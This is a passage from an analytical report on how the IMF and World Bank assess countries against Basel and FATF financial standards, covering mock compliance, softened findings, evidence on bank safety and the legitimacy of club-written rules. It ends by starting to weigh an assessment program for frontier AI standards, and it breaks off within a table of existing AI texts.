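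The IMF rated its own work more favorably, judging that completed projects had fully or largely achieved 79 percent of their intended outcomes. But such an outcome can be a new manual or a draft law. Goldsbrough's team and Oomes and colleagues relied mainly on interviews, surveys and case studies, and did not compare recipients with similar countries that got no help. The evidence shows that the help was usually competent and welcome, but it is much weaker on how many of the reforms would have happened anyway.

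### Whose purposes the money serves

On a generous reading, governments want better supervisors and donors pay for the help. A government must formally request help from the money laundering fund, and the IMF received 48 new requests in the year to April 2026. Much of the work has little to do with club standards. The stability fund spent almost a quarter of its first-phase money on financial statistics, and its advisers taught central banks to run stress tests and lend to banks in an emergency. Some countries too rich to qualify for donor money have themselves paid the IMF for help against money laundering.

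A more suspicious reading is that club members are paying to spread their own rules. All eight countries that financed the first phase of the stability fund sit on the Basel Committee. Eleven of the twelve donors to the anti-money-laundering fund are FATF members, and they made about 95 percent of the pledges. The twelfth, Qatar, is represented in the FATF only through the Gulf Co-operation Council.

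The funds' stated aims also fit this reading. The anti-money-laundering fund exists largely to help countries comply with the FATF's standards. One of the stability fund's first-phase goals was for banks to have "strong capital and liquidity positions", and the fund tested this by checking whether the country had put Basel II or III into its laws and regulations. A country that wrote a different but equally sound capital rule would have failed that test. The fund's list of goals for its second phase no longer mentions Basel.

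Governments' requests for help cannot settle the matter alone, because the clubs create some of the demand. Oomes and colleagues found that recipients especially valued help that improved their FATF ratings, above all if they had low ratings or risked grey-listing. A finance minister who fears the grey list will sincerely want help with the FATF's rules, but might never have thought to ask for it otherwise. Even a government that pays for the advice itself may do so because it fears the list.

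Donors' motives are also hard to separate from their beliefs. A Swedish official may support Basel III in Africa because it protects Swedish banks, because it protects African depositors, or for both reasons. It is more useful to ask what the funds will and will not pay for:

- **Requests turned down.** The IMF lists the countries that asked for help against money laundering. A list of refusals, with reasons, would reveal more. If the IMF mainly refused countries whose agencies were too weak to use the help, that would support the generous reading. If it refused those that wanted to depart from the FATF's rules, that would support the suspicious one. Oomes and colleagues found that donors' requests were among the things that influenced which projects went ahead, but not how often they decided the matter.
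- **Help with rules that depart from the standard.** Congo's simplified version of Basel III is a start, as is the IMF's work in the West Bank and Gaza, where it helped to design a regime for failing banks that was consistent with international standards but "proportionate to the environment". Both are lighter versions of a standard, not alternatives to it. A stronger test would be a fund that paid for a rule knowing that assessors would later mark it down.
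- **Help declined.** Of the 26 countries reviewed in the stability fund's first phase, only Bangladesh and Nicaragua had no approved follow-up project. If those governments looked at the plan and said no, without suffering for it, the offer was a true inducement. It is unclear whether they did.

On present evidence, most recipients seem to want the help, and donors seem to offer it mainly for rules the clubs have written. Both can be true because, as in the invented example, a country can gain from an offer that also steers it away from the rule it would have chosen. The advisers in Congo had some freedom to adapt the standard, but no one appears to have offered the central bank the same money to write a different one.

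## Adoption, compliance and mock compliance

Suppose an IMF and World Bank team finds that a country's banks are hiding bad loans and recommends a rule that any loan more than 90 days overdue must count as bad. Two years later, the country has such a rule. The recommendation looks like a success, but the country's adoption of the rule could mean any of four things.

The country has *adopted* the rule once its laws or regulations contain it. It *complies* if banks classify their loans as the rule requires and supervisors correct the banks that don't. The assessment has *changed policy* if the country would have acted later, or not at all, without it. Finance is *safer* if banks fail less often, or do less damage when they fail.

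A country can achieve one of these without the others, so each needs its own kind of evidence. It may adopt the rule only because it wants to join the European Union, in which case the assessment changed nothing. It may also comply fully and still have a crisis that starts in an area the rule does not cover.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The country adopted the rule | The text of the law or regulation | Treating the text as proof that banks obey it |
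| The country complies | Loan files, inspection records, penalties | Relying on the banks' own figures |
| The assessment changed policy | A comparison with similar countries that had no assessment, or a record of how officials made the decision | Counting every reform that came afterwards |
| Finance became safer | Bank failures and losses over many years | Assuming that a country with good grades must be safe |

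A graded FSAP provides evidence of both adoption and compliance, because assessors look at practice as well as law. Most evidence that assessments changed policy comes from asking the people involved.

### What evaluators and governments reported

For a 2006 evaluation, Goldsbrough's team at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined 25 FSAPs in depth, reading the documents, interviewing officials and visiting some of the countries. They chose the 25 to cover early and later assessments, simple and complex financial systems, and different regions. They also surveyed national authorities, FSAP teams, and IMF and World Bank staff. For each country, they tried to trace the recommendations through the domestic debate to particular decisions.

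| Change after the FSAP | Countries |
|---|---|
| New or amended financial laws or regulations | **14:** Bulgaria, Chile, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Romania, Russia, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea |
| New or reorganised institutions, such as a financial stability division in the central bank | **7:** Bulgaria, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Romania, Slovenia, South Africa |
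| Momentum for broader reform, or a significant change in thinking | **9:** Bulgaria, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Mexico, Romania, Russia, Slovenia, South Korea |
| New practices, such as regular stress tests (only countries not listed above) | **4:** Brazil, Cameroon, Germany, Philippines |

Twenty of the 25 countries appear at least once, but the team required only some evidence, typically an official's statement, that the FSAP had contributed to a change. Some of the reforms had started before the assessors arrived. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovenia were also preparing to join the European Union, which gave them another strong reason to reform. The team acknowledged that it could rarely attribute a change to the FSAP alone.

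The longest row in the table covers laws and regulations, so it mainly shows adoption. It includes the Dominican Republic, which began work on a new monetary and financial law with the IMF's help. Yet the country had a banking crisis less than a year after its FSAP, and the evaluators called it their most dramatic example of a missed opportunity.

In its parallel evaluation, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group examined whether assessments influenced the World Bank's own work in each country. It found a significant effect in 42 percent of cases and a minor one in 34 percent, for example where an FSAP confirmed what staff already knew. About a quarter of cases had no reported effect. These figures don't measure what governments did with the findings.

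The same evaluators found that national authorities reported carrying out most of the recommendations, but IMF and World Bank staff had seen less evidence that the critical reforms had happened. So had the evaluators when they reviewed the World Bank's country programs. They considered it too early to measure whether the assessment program had made financial systems safer.

More than a decade later, governments and IMF staff still disagreed about how far countries had implemented FSAP recommendations. In a 2019 survey that Oura and colleagues reported, 54 percent of national authorities said they had mostly implemented their recommendations, 43 percent said partially and 3 percent said mostly not. (The review's text gives a combined figure of almost 95 percent for the first two groups, but the figures in its chart add up to 97.) In 2014 only 30 percent had said "mostly". The IMF economists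 who lead Article IV missions were less positive and thought countries had partially or mostly implemented about three-quarters of the recommendations.

The governments' answers call for caution, partly because the officials who gave them may have been responsible for the reforms. "Partially implemented" could describe a law that lacks only a final vote or one that a committee has barely discussed. The figures also don't show which recommendations were left undone. Suppose nine of an FSAP's ten recommendations concern manuals and data, and the tenth would let the supervisor close a bank owned by the president's family. A government that carries out only the first nine can truthfully report that it has implemented most of the advice. The survey suggests that this is a real problem, because authorities cited political constraints, which matter most when a reform needs legislation.

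The rise from 30 to 54 percent is encouraging, but it could have happened without governments trying harder. The later teams may have made recommendations that were easier to carry out, or the governments in the second survey may have had more time.

Even a perfectly honest answer would not show what the assessment achieved. For that, we would need to know:

effect of assessments = share of reforms carried out with an assessment − share that would have been carried out without one

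The surveys estimate what share of recommended reforms countries carried out, but none of these evaluations estimated what share they would have carried out without an assessment. If countries carried out 55 percent and would have carried out 40 percent anyway, assessments account for 15 percentage points. If they would have carried out all 55 percent anyway, assessments account for none of the reforms.

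This would be hard to do now, because governments that volunteered may have been keener on reform anyway, and by the end of 2020 the members without any assessment were too small financially to make a good comparison. It might be better to compare countries that, in the program's early years, had an FSAP soon after asking with similar countries that were still waiting.

The Independent Evaluation Office returned to the subject in 2019 with a wider evaluation of the IMF's financial surveillance. It recommended integrating FSAPs more closely with Article IV consultations and basing the frequency of FSAPs more on risk. In *Assessing the FSAP*, a background paper for that evaluation, Caprio (2019) found that national authorities considered the assessments rigorous and of high quality, although the quality varied. Caprio also pointed out that they happen too rarely to catch risks that change quickly.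 Countries swing between stricter and laxer enforcement of financial rules, so a supervisor that earned good grades could be much more lenient by the time the next team arrives.

### Mock compliance in East Asia

After the 1997 crisis, East Asian governments were under heavy pressure to adopt international financial standards. Andrew Walter, then at the London School of Economics, studied whether the region's banks and officials followed the new rules.

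Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, distinguishes implementation, which means bringing official policy into line with a standard, from compliance, which means behaving as the standard prescribes. A reform can fail at four points:

- **Ratification failure.** Parliament refuses to pass the law.
- **Regulatory forbearance.** The government has the law but deliberately does not enforce it, for example by letting an insolvent bank stay open.
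- **Administrative failure.** The agency in charge lacks skilled staff, obstructs the reform or takes bribes.
- **Private sector defection.** Banks and companies ignore the rule because enforcement is weak.

Walter's 2008 book *Governing finance* used the term "mock compliance" for cases where a government adopts a standard on paper but behaviour departs from it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the government is unwilling or unable to enforce the standard. A government that has promised the reform to the IMF in return for a loan has a reason to say it is unable.

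Walter's explanation depends on what it costs banks and companies to obey the rule and what it costs outsiders to check that they do. Banks and companies pay immediately, while the benefits of a more stable financial system are uncertain, come later and are spread across the whole population. If both costs are high, a government can adopt the rule to please foreign investors but not enforce it, which pleases its own banks.

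A financial crisis makes mock compliance more tempting because it increases both the pressure to adopt a rule and the cost of obeying it. A strict definition of bad loans costs banks little when nearly everyone is repaying, but it could bankrupt much of the banking system when a third of borrowers have stopped.

Walter first compared the IMF's standard for publishing economic data with international accounting standards. The data standard costs private companies little, and anyone can see on the IMF's website whether a country meets it. The accounting standards are expensive for companies with something to hide, and outsiders find compliance much harder to check. At the end of 2003, eight of ten major East Asian economies met the data standard, but none had fully adopted international or American accounting standards. This supports the idea that costs affect whether governments adopt a standard.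 It is not a clear example of mock compliance, because these governments had not fully adopted the accounting standards even on paper.

Bank capital is a better example. About 90 percent of countries in a World Bank survey said they had adopted the Basel Committee's minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. Walter compared the average capital ratios that banks reported in early 2002 with the financial strength ratings that Moody's, a credit rating agency, gave them a year later. These ratings run from A (strongest) to E (weakest) and do not account for the chance of a government rescue.

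| Country or territory | Official average capital ratio | Moody's rating for financial strength |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | **19.3%** | **E** |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | **12.4%** | **B** |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D− |
| Japan | 10.5% | D− |

Moody's gave Indonesian banks its lowest rating, even though they reported much more capital than American banks. A well-capitalised bank can be weak for other reasons, so this mismatch does not prove that the Indonesian banks were breaking the Basel rules. Walter's details about how banks calculated their capital are more convincing evidence.

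In April 2000, Thailand began to let banks treat some renegotiated loans as healthy immediately, whereas American banks had to wait for six months of repayments. The Thai central bank's own figures showed that many of these loans later went bad again. Singapore's regulator made the DBS group, which included the Thai bank Thai Danu, disclose how much the two countries' rules differed. Under Singapore's rules, Thai Danu's bad loans would have been about five times higher, and the bank would have been technically insolvent, though it was solvent by Thai standards.

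Japan was a founding member of the Basel Committee, but its banks' reported capital also made them look stronger than they were. More than half of the core capital of its major banks consisted of deferred tax assets, mostly tax savings they hoped to get by setting past losses against future profits. These are of little use to a bank that makes no profits. In March 2003 they made up all the core capital of two of the seven largest banks. Japan let banks count five years of these tax savings, while the United States allowed only one year's worth, or a maximum of 10 percent of core capital.

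Part of what Walter calls a compliance gap was a gap in the Basel rules themselves. As Walter notes, the 1988 capital accord was weak on how much banks must set aside for bad loans and on what counts as capital. A government could therefore follow the text and still defeat its purpose.

Forbearance is sometimes reasonable. Applying the American rule on deferred tax would probably have forced Japan to recapitalise, nationalise or close most of its important banks. But forbearance can cause problems later. South Korea let its banks expand rapidly into credit cards to rebuild their profits after the crisis, and they soon had a new set of bad loans.

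Singapore and Hong Kong, by contrast, required banks to hold capital of at least 12 percent. Walter argues that they could be strict because the crisis had hurt their banks less, and that they wanted to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If so, their banks' health was at least as much a precondition for compliance as a result of it.

*Governing finance* extends the argument to bank supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, and both subjects in Malaysia and South Korea. Walter concludes that the depth of the crisis and family ownership of companies made real compliance expensive for businesses and difficult for politicians. *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* (Carney 2011) similarly finds that, on corporate governance, people in the region "generally feign compliance" with the international rules.

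The IMF and World Bank encouraged governments to adopt the standards, partly through loan conditions, but Walter doubts that they wanted to expose how little some governments complied. An announcement that a country's banks were insolvent could start a run, force the government into a rescue it could not afford and damage its relations with the two institutions. The IMF's programs in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand also required governments to remove controls on finance. This was more dangerous if governments adopted the stricter supervisory rules that were supposed to come with it but largely failed to enforce them.

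However, these cases provide more evidence about the effects of loan conditions and market pressure than about those of assessments. By early 2004, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had published no assessments of their compliance. Japan had published one in 2003, which Walter found unusually critical in places. A team that reads loan files and compares national rules with stricter ones is well placed to discover mock compliance, as the assessors of Uzbekistan's bad loans showed in 2024. It is less clear whether such a team will report mock compliance publicly.

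### Softened messages

Goldsbrough's team compared how candid assessors were at successive stages of reporting. Assessors were bluntest in the slides they showed officials at the end of a mission, which also contained the most market-sensitive information. The confidential draft was more cautious, but the main report to the IMF's Board was not significantly less candid than that draft. Reports that governments later published were about as candid as those they kept secret, so the prospect of publication does not seem to have been the main reason for cautious language.

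The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that a government or the institutions' own management had sometimes pressed staff to soften what they wrote. In other cases, staff chose to deliver their most important messages in person.

Both things happened in the Dominican Republic before its banking crisis. The government and the IMF's country economists pressured the FSAP team, which toned down some of its language between the slides and the report to the Board but kept its main warnings. The Article IV report then stated that the authorities agreed with the key findings. According to Goldsbrough, this statement "papered over many substantial disagreements". At the Board meeting in June 2002, directors asked the deputy leader of the FSAP team only a few technical questions.

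The public learned even less, because the FSAP report remained unpublished. The only public sign of the IMF's views was a notice after the meeting, in which the Board "was encouraged by the progress made" on laws and regulations. The notice gave depositors no indication that assessors had found the banks short of capital.

A franker notice might have made the government act, or it might have started the run several months earlier. Delivering bad news in private is a reasonable answer to this dilemma, and the evaluators thought it appropriate for the slides to be blunter than the written reports. But private warnings work only if the officials in the room want to fix the problem. If they don't, nobody outside the room knows enough to put pressure on them.

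South Korea's case was less clear-cut because the FSAP team had missed part of the danger. The team expressed concern about household debt but did not single out credit cards, and the IMF's country economists then played down the household debt risk in their Article IV report. The card companies later ran into serious trouble.

Counting grades can also weaken an assessment's warning. Goldsbrough's team thought many assessments focused too much on how many principles a country met and too little on how much damage the remaining gaps could do. A country might comply with 22 of 25 principles and still be in danger if one of the other three concerned loans to the banks' own shareholders. Assessors usually distinguished law from practice, but often did not stress how badly a weak supervisor could undermine a good law.

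More recent evidence on candour comes mostly from governments. Oura and colleagues report that about 90 percent of national authorities in the 2019 survey considered the recommendations clear, candid, well prioritised and well sequenced. But these officials had also heard the advice in person, so their answers are weak evidence of whether parliaments and depositors received the same message. Governments have at least become more willing to publish the main reports, especially in emerging and developing economies.

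### Whether countries that comply have safer banks

If the Core Principles work, banks should be safer in countries that follow them more closely. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2010), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk*, tested this with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's risk with a Z-score, which is usually calculated as:

Z = (average return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

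The standard deviation shows how much the bank's return varies from year to year. A bank with an average return of 1 percent, capital worth 9 percent of its assets and a standard deviation of 2 percent has a Z-score of (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5. Its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between these scores and a country's compliance with the Core Principles, either overall or on any individual component. They also found no robust link between compliance and the risk of the banking system as a whole. They reported the same results in the 2011 journal version.

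*Does Basel compliance matter for bank performance?* (Ayadi, Naceur and colleagues, 2016) examined whether compliance makes banks more efficient. An earlier version of the study found that it had "no association with bank efficiency", as Central Banking's *IMF paper finds no link between efficiency and Basel compliance* reported. This is less damaging to the Core Principles than finding no effect on safety would be, because they are meant to make banks safe. A rule that makes a bank check its borrowers more carefully could easily raise its costs.

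The results on safety are harder to dismiss, especially since the IMF's own staff found no strong statistical link between how closely countries followed the standards and how well they came through the 2008 crisis. The Core Principles may not work, but three other explanations are also plausible.

First, mock compliance distorts the Z-score, because the score uses the banks' own accounts. A bank that hides its bad loans reports higher profits and more capital, and its profits may also look steadier. Thai Danu would have had a much better score under Thai rules than under Singapore's. If banks hide the most losses where supervision is worst, the data will make badly supervised banks look safer than they are.

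Governments may also tighten supervision because their banks are in trouble. Strict rules and weak banks would then appear together, even if the rules were helping.

Finally, the grades may be too crude. A statistical index of compliance has to do something very similar to counting grades, and the Basel Committee warns against comparing countries that way.

Given these explanations, the studies do not show that good supervision is useless. But there is still no solid statistical evidence that countries with better grades have safer banks. Such evidence would not, in any case, show that assessments had improved the grades.

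### What can be attributed to the assessments

The spread of stress testing is probably the best example of the FSAP's effect on policy. In 11 of the 25 countries that Goldsbrough's team studied, the authorities began to publish a financial stability report after their FSAP, or to include stress tests in one. Officials in a significant number of countries said the FSAP had given them momentum to improve their methods. This is plausible, because national staff often first saw stress tests, or more advanced versions of them, when the FSAP team ran them. But the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Forum were encouraging the same change, so the FSAP was one cause among several.

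Assessments also helped officials win arguments at home. The benefit authorities mentioned most often was an independent second opinion, which they used within government and with legislators. In Germany, the FSAP raised questions about insurance that officials had treated as "taboo". In Ireland, it influenced a debate about how to organise the new financial regulator. In several countries, including Costa Rica, India and Mexico, conversations between assessors and senior officials mattered more than the final report.

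Assessments had the most effect where the government was already committed to reform. Uzbekistan seems to fit this pattern, since it had assessed itself and begun adopting Basel rules years before its first FSAP. In such a country, an assessment can make reforms faster, better designed or easier to get through parliament. It may achieve little when the government rejects the diagnosis, as in the Dominican Republic.

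The best-established benefit was to the IMF itself. Goldsbrough's team concluded that the FSAP had significantly deepened the IMF's understanding of countries' financial systems. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Evaluation Office Announces Release of Report* (2006), the Board agreed that the program had distinctly improved the IMF's ability to monitor those systems.

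No one has shown that FSAPs have prevented banking crises, and showing it would be very difficult. Suppose each of 150 countries has a 4 percent chance of a banking crisis in any year, and assessments cut this to 3.2 percent. Over ten years, the expected number of crises would fall from 60 to 48. Preventing 12 crises would be a large benefit, but it would be hard to detect, because the total could easily vary by eight or more through chance alone, and by much more if crises spread from one country to another.

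The case that assessments spread the Basel and FATF rules worldwide is weaker than the case that they improved stress tests, because governments had so many other reasons to adopt the rules, including IMF loans, foreign investors, EU membership and the FATF's lists. Assessments probably did more to show governments where their rules or supervision fell short, and to help officials who already wanted to fix the problems.

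## Does passing through a universal institution make a rule legitimate?

Moldova had no part in writing the Basel Core Principles, but it belongs to the IMF and the World Bank, whose Boards recognised them in 2001. A defender of the system could argue that Moldova has therefore agreed to them:

1. Nearly every state, including Moldova, belongs to the IMF and the World Bank.
2. The Boards of the two institutions endorsed the standards.
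3. States that join the institutions accept their Boards' decisions.
4. So the standards have the consent of the countries they reach.

If this argument works, a club can write a rule for the whole world and obtain the world's consent through two Board decisions.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule, which is different from people believing that it does. Countries have some reason to follow such an institution's rules, whatever they think of a particular one. A Moldovan official who thinks a capital rule is mediocre needs this kind of reason to adopt it, while one who thinks the rule suits Moldovan banks already has a reason.

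### Checking the premises

The first premise is true, but the IMF's members are governments, and some of them abuse their own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane argue that such a government's consent cannot make an institution legitimate, because the government has no legitimacy to pass on. A democracy like Moldova faces a different difficulty.

The second premise is also true, but the Boards only recognised the standards as useful for their staff's work. Members let staff use the standards without promising to follow them, and stayed free to decline them.

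The third premise is the weakest. Moldova joined the IMF in 1992, five years before the Core Principles existed. It accepted a procedure for making decisions, which is not the same as agreeing to every result. Buchanan and Keohane note that as the chain of delegation from citizens to officials grows longer, the public's influence can become nominal. Here the chain runs from Moldovan voters to their government, to a director who also represents the Netherlands and Belgium, and then to a Board that cannot change the Basel Committee's text.

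The premises therefore support only the narrower conclusion that Moldova has agreed to let the IMF examine its financial policies, and to let IMF staff use the Core Principles if Moldova asks for a grade, but has not agreed to the principles themselves.

### Unequal votes

The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes at the IMF. According to the World Bank, it had 16.05 percent in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026. In December 2025 it had 9.56 percent in the arm that lends to the poorest countries. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* gives Afghanistan 0.05 percent in the main arm.

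Poor countries would not have much weight even if they all voted together. The IMF has about 25 low-income members, with quotas that average very roughly SDR 250 million. Each member also has about 1,450 basic votes, and the total is about 5 million, so their combined share is approximately:

25 × (1,450 + 2,500) ÷ 5,000,000 = 2 percent

A large member's share of the vote can also understate its influence. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech that found that the United States' power at the IMF was much greater than its share of the votes. Power here means how often a member's votes turn a losing side into a winning one.

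Suppose country A has 40 votes and B, C and D have 20 each, and a decision needs 51. A can win with any one of the others, but without A all three must agree. A's departure would make six of the possible winning groups lose, while B's, C's and D's would each make two lose. By this measure, A has half the power with 40 percent of the votes. If a decision needs 85 votes, all four must agree, so each has a quarter of the power.

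Endorsing a standard takes an ordinary majority, so the United States cannot block it alone. But the United States has a higher voting power index under an ordinary majority than under the 85 percent rule that gives it a veto.

Members who put in more money have a good claim to more say over how the IMF lends it, but a much less convincing claim to more say over what banking law Ghana should have.

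### A vote without amendments

The Boards could accept a club's standard, reject it or set conditions, but they could not amend its text, and more equal votes would not give directors that power. By setting conditions for the FATF, the Boards won fairer procedures but little change to the rules.

Schneider objected in 2002 that "'Ownership' is meaningless without representation." At the time, 21 of the 25 national officials on the Financial Stability Forum came from the G7. Schneider wanted developing countries to join as full members, and argued that governments would not carry out standards properly unless they were convinced that the standards suited them.

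People who write a rule tend to have their own country's banks in mind. *The Future of Global Financial Regulation* (Jones and Knaack, 2017) gives the example of credit ratings. Under Basel III, the capital a bank must hold against a loan to a company can depend on the company's rating. Many developing countries have no domestic rating agency, and the global agencies cover only the largest companies. The global agencies also tend to cap a company's rating at its country's, so a sound company in a poor country can look riskier than it is. An African director at the IMF's Board sees the text too late to fix this.

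### Whether a borrower's consent is free

Consent makes an institution legitimate only if the consent is substantially voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's membership of a body such as the World Trade Organization is voluntary in this sense, because the state would lose so much by staying out.

A government that needs a loan has even less choice. Schneider reports that Ecuador had to publish its ROSC on economic data to secure an IMF loan, and that loans to Uruguay, Ghana and Brazil included recommendations from assessments of their compliance with the standards. Germany, by contrast, did not publish its ROSC on fiscal transparency until late 2003, and the delay had no serious effect on its credit rating.

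Pressure alone doesn't cancel consent. A patient who agrees to an operation because the alternative is death has still agreed to it. We would feel differently if the surgeon also insisted on a second operation that suited the hospital. A loan condition is easier to defend if it deals with the cause of the crisis than if it mainly spreads the lenders' preferred rules. In the late 1990s the G7 governments could use loan conditions for both purposes because they had so much influence in both the IMF and the clubs.

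The usual reply is that countries outside the clubs may adapt the standards or ignore them. *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (Walter 2019) emphasises that the Basel rules leave a lot of discretion. The head of Indonesia's financial regulator said in 2017 that it would "always prioritize national interests" when it applied international standards, even though Indonesia is a member of the Basel Committee.

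Yet by 2015, 70 countries outside the Basel Committee were applying at least one part of Basel II, and 41 at least one part of Basel III. Jones and Knaack report that many regulators considered adoption necessary to attract investors, to supervise foreign banks and to help their own banks expand abroad. Countries often adopted complex rules although simpler versions existed. Walter found no strong evidence that markets punish countries for departing from the Basel rules, so some of these regulators may have overestimated the danger, and others may have exaggerated it to win arguments with their own politicians. In either case, a Board's endorsement does little to make the choice freer, and it may make refusal look worse.

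### Who answers for a bad rule

In *Developing global standards*, Jacqueline Best argues that the IMF and World Bank's reliance on standards gives them "deniability". They leave others to put pressure on a country, which distances the two institutions somewhat from the results. Because the country is responsible for complying, it also takes much of the blame if things go wrong.

Suppose a new capital rule makes Ghanaian banks stop lending to small farms. Members of parliament complain to the central bank, whose officials reply that IMF assessors had criticised the old rule. The assessors say they only applied the Basel Committee's text. The Committee's secretariat points out that its standards have no legal force and that Ghana was free to ignore them. All three answers are true, but the farmers still don't know whom to hold responsible.

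Assessment reports state which text the assessors used, so a rule's authorship is public, but knowing the author doesn't help much. According to Buchanan and Keohane, holding someone accountable requires a standard to judge them by, information about what they did, and a way to penalize them for failure. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Ghanaian voters can remove only the Ghanaian government, which had the least say in the rule.

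### Whether good results are enough

Few people think a safe aircraft engine design needs a United Nations vote. One could argue that bank rules are similar, and that if the Basel Committee's experts know how to prevent bank failures, it hardly matters which countries those experts come from.

Buchanan and Keohane partly support this reply. They think an institution's legitimacy depends partly on whether it provides benefits countries could not otherwise get. They also reject requiring every state's consent, because this would give tyrannies a veto. They observe that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them. The FATF's treatment of non-members before its bargain with the IMF and World Bank supports this point.

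But studies of the Core Principles have not shown that they make banks safer, which weakens the argument from results. Expertise also settles only some questions. An expert can estimate how much capital a bank needs to survive a recession, but a poor country makes a political choice when it decides whether to accept a slightly higher risk of bank failure so that more small businesses can borrow. The clubs' mandates focus on financial stability, and Jones and Knaack want to add wider access to finance as a second goal.

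### What the new seats of 2009 gave

The best reply to the complaint that small groups of countries wrote the rules is that those groups admitted more countries. In March 2009 the Financial Stability Forum (2009) invited the 11 G20 countries that were not yet members to join, along with Spain and the European Commission. The Basel Committee had admitted the same 11 countries by June.

New members of the Basel Committee have the same formal status as old ones, and because the Committee decides by consensus, they can block a proposal together. Walter describes two cases in which this seems to have mattered. Between 2009 and 2011, emerging countries objected that new capital rules would make trade finance, the short-term credit behind imports and exports, scarcer and more expensive. Development banks and some European members shared this worry, and the Committee found a solution that satisfied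 the emerging countries. Later, the Committee considered making all banks hold capital against their own government's debt. Rich and emerging members both objected, and in December 2017 the Committee acknowledged it had no consensus and left the old treatment in place.

In both cases the emerging countries had rich allies, and they softened or stopped an existing proposal. Basel rules that they started are harder to find. Duvvuri Subbarao, who led India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, complained that the advanced economies agreed on deals beforehand and presented them to the meeting almost as a fait accompli. Emerging markets, Subbarao said, "have a vote but not a voice". A later deputy governor of the same bank thought this was slowly changing. Chinese officials have become more confident of their influence, and Indonesian officials told Walter that they were broadly satisfied, partly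 because they learned so much from the other regulators. But officials from one emerging country said they lacked the detailed bank data to participate fully in some technical discussions.

Most of the world's countries still have no seat on the FSB. It consults about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through six regional groups (FSB 2026), but roughly half of the IMF's members have neither a seat nor a place in a group. Jones and Knaack could not tell how much influence the outside jurisdictions in these groups had, because the published meeting summaries contain so little. Some officials from emerging countries told Walter that communication in the groups was too "one-way", with the FSB and the Basel Committee mostly explaining their own work. Anyone may comment on the Basel Committee's drafts, but regulators and firms from developing countries have never made up more than 20 percent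 of commenters.

The countries that joined in 2009 may not push for others to be admitted. When Walter asked their officials whether non-members from their region should get seats, they usually preferred to keep the membership as it was and rely on the regional groups. The 2009 expansion gave perhaps a dozen large economies a role in drafting the rules, mostly through the power to object, and gave countries like Moldova and Ghana a chance to comment.

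### Authorship, adoption and application

Buchanan and Keohane judge whole institutions, but their tests can also apply to the different stages a rule goes through. A rule may be legitimate at one stage and not at another.

| Stage | What makes the rule legitimate | What the IMF and World Bank add |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The people it affects have a say in the text, or at least a way to get it revised | Very little: comments from staff and directors |
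| Adoption | Each country accepts it freely and could refuse | Some: open discussion and a formal right to decline, but also loan conditions |
| Application | Examiners treat like cases alike and let countries answer | The most: a common method and a right of reply |

Suppose five states write a good rule on deposit insurance, and every other state then votes on whether to adopt it. None of them needs a loan, any state can refuse without being punished, and all of them accept. The narrow authorship hardly seems to matter here, because countries often copy good laws from one another.

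A difficulty arises when the five states amend the rule, because the others voted for the old text and their consent doesn't automatically extend to the new one. The FATF's 2004 amendment raised a version of this problem when IMF and World Bank staff adopted it before the IMF's Board had endorsed it. The five states could avoid the problem by asking for a new vote on each amendment or by sharing the drafting. If they do neither, the other states' free choice to accept one rule gradually becomes a standing permission for five governments to legislate for everyone.

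Suppose all states write a rule on bank supervision together and adopt it freely, but inspectors visit only the countries too weak to refuse them. Although nobody can object to how the rule was written or adopted, the weak countries still have a serious complaint, because they agreed to a rule for everyone and only they are inspected. When several important countries declined to take part in the FSAP in its early years, other governments had a milder form of the same complaint.

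Buchanan and Keohane would call this a failure of integrity, meaning a large gap between what an institution professes and what it does. Their example is Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF was systematically more lenient with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. The weak countries would still have good reasons to supervise their banks properly, but much less reason to accept the inspectors' authority. Inspectors can visit some countries more often than others for a relevant reason, such as how much damage a country's banks could do abroad, but a country's inability to refuse is not one.

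## What an assessment program for frontier AI standards would need

A few governments may well write the rules for frontier AI, as a few did for banks. In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, backed a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). The question is whether a universal institution could then assess countries against those governments' standards.

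The financial record suggests that such a program needs five things:

1. A settled text that states what a government must do.
2. Assessors who have the skill to judge a government's work and permission to read its confidential files.
3. A mandate in the institution's charter.
4. Something countries want that depends on the result, such as a loan.
5. Submission by the states that write the rules.

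The IMF and World Bank met only some of the five requirements when they started. The United States stayed out of the FSAP for ten years, and most assessments had no loan attached. A program for AI could also start before meeting them all, but in late 2026 it would fall short on all five.

### The texts that exist

The table shows the main candidates. The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

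| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Developers that sign it | Assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, as one way of showing that they comply with EU law |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Answer a questionnaire, for publication, on how they manage risks |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
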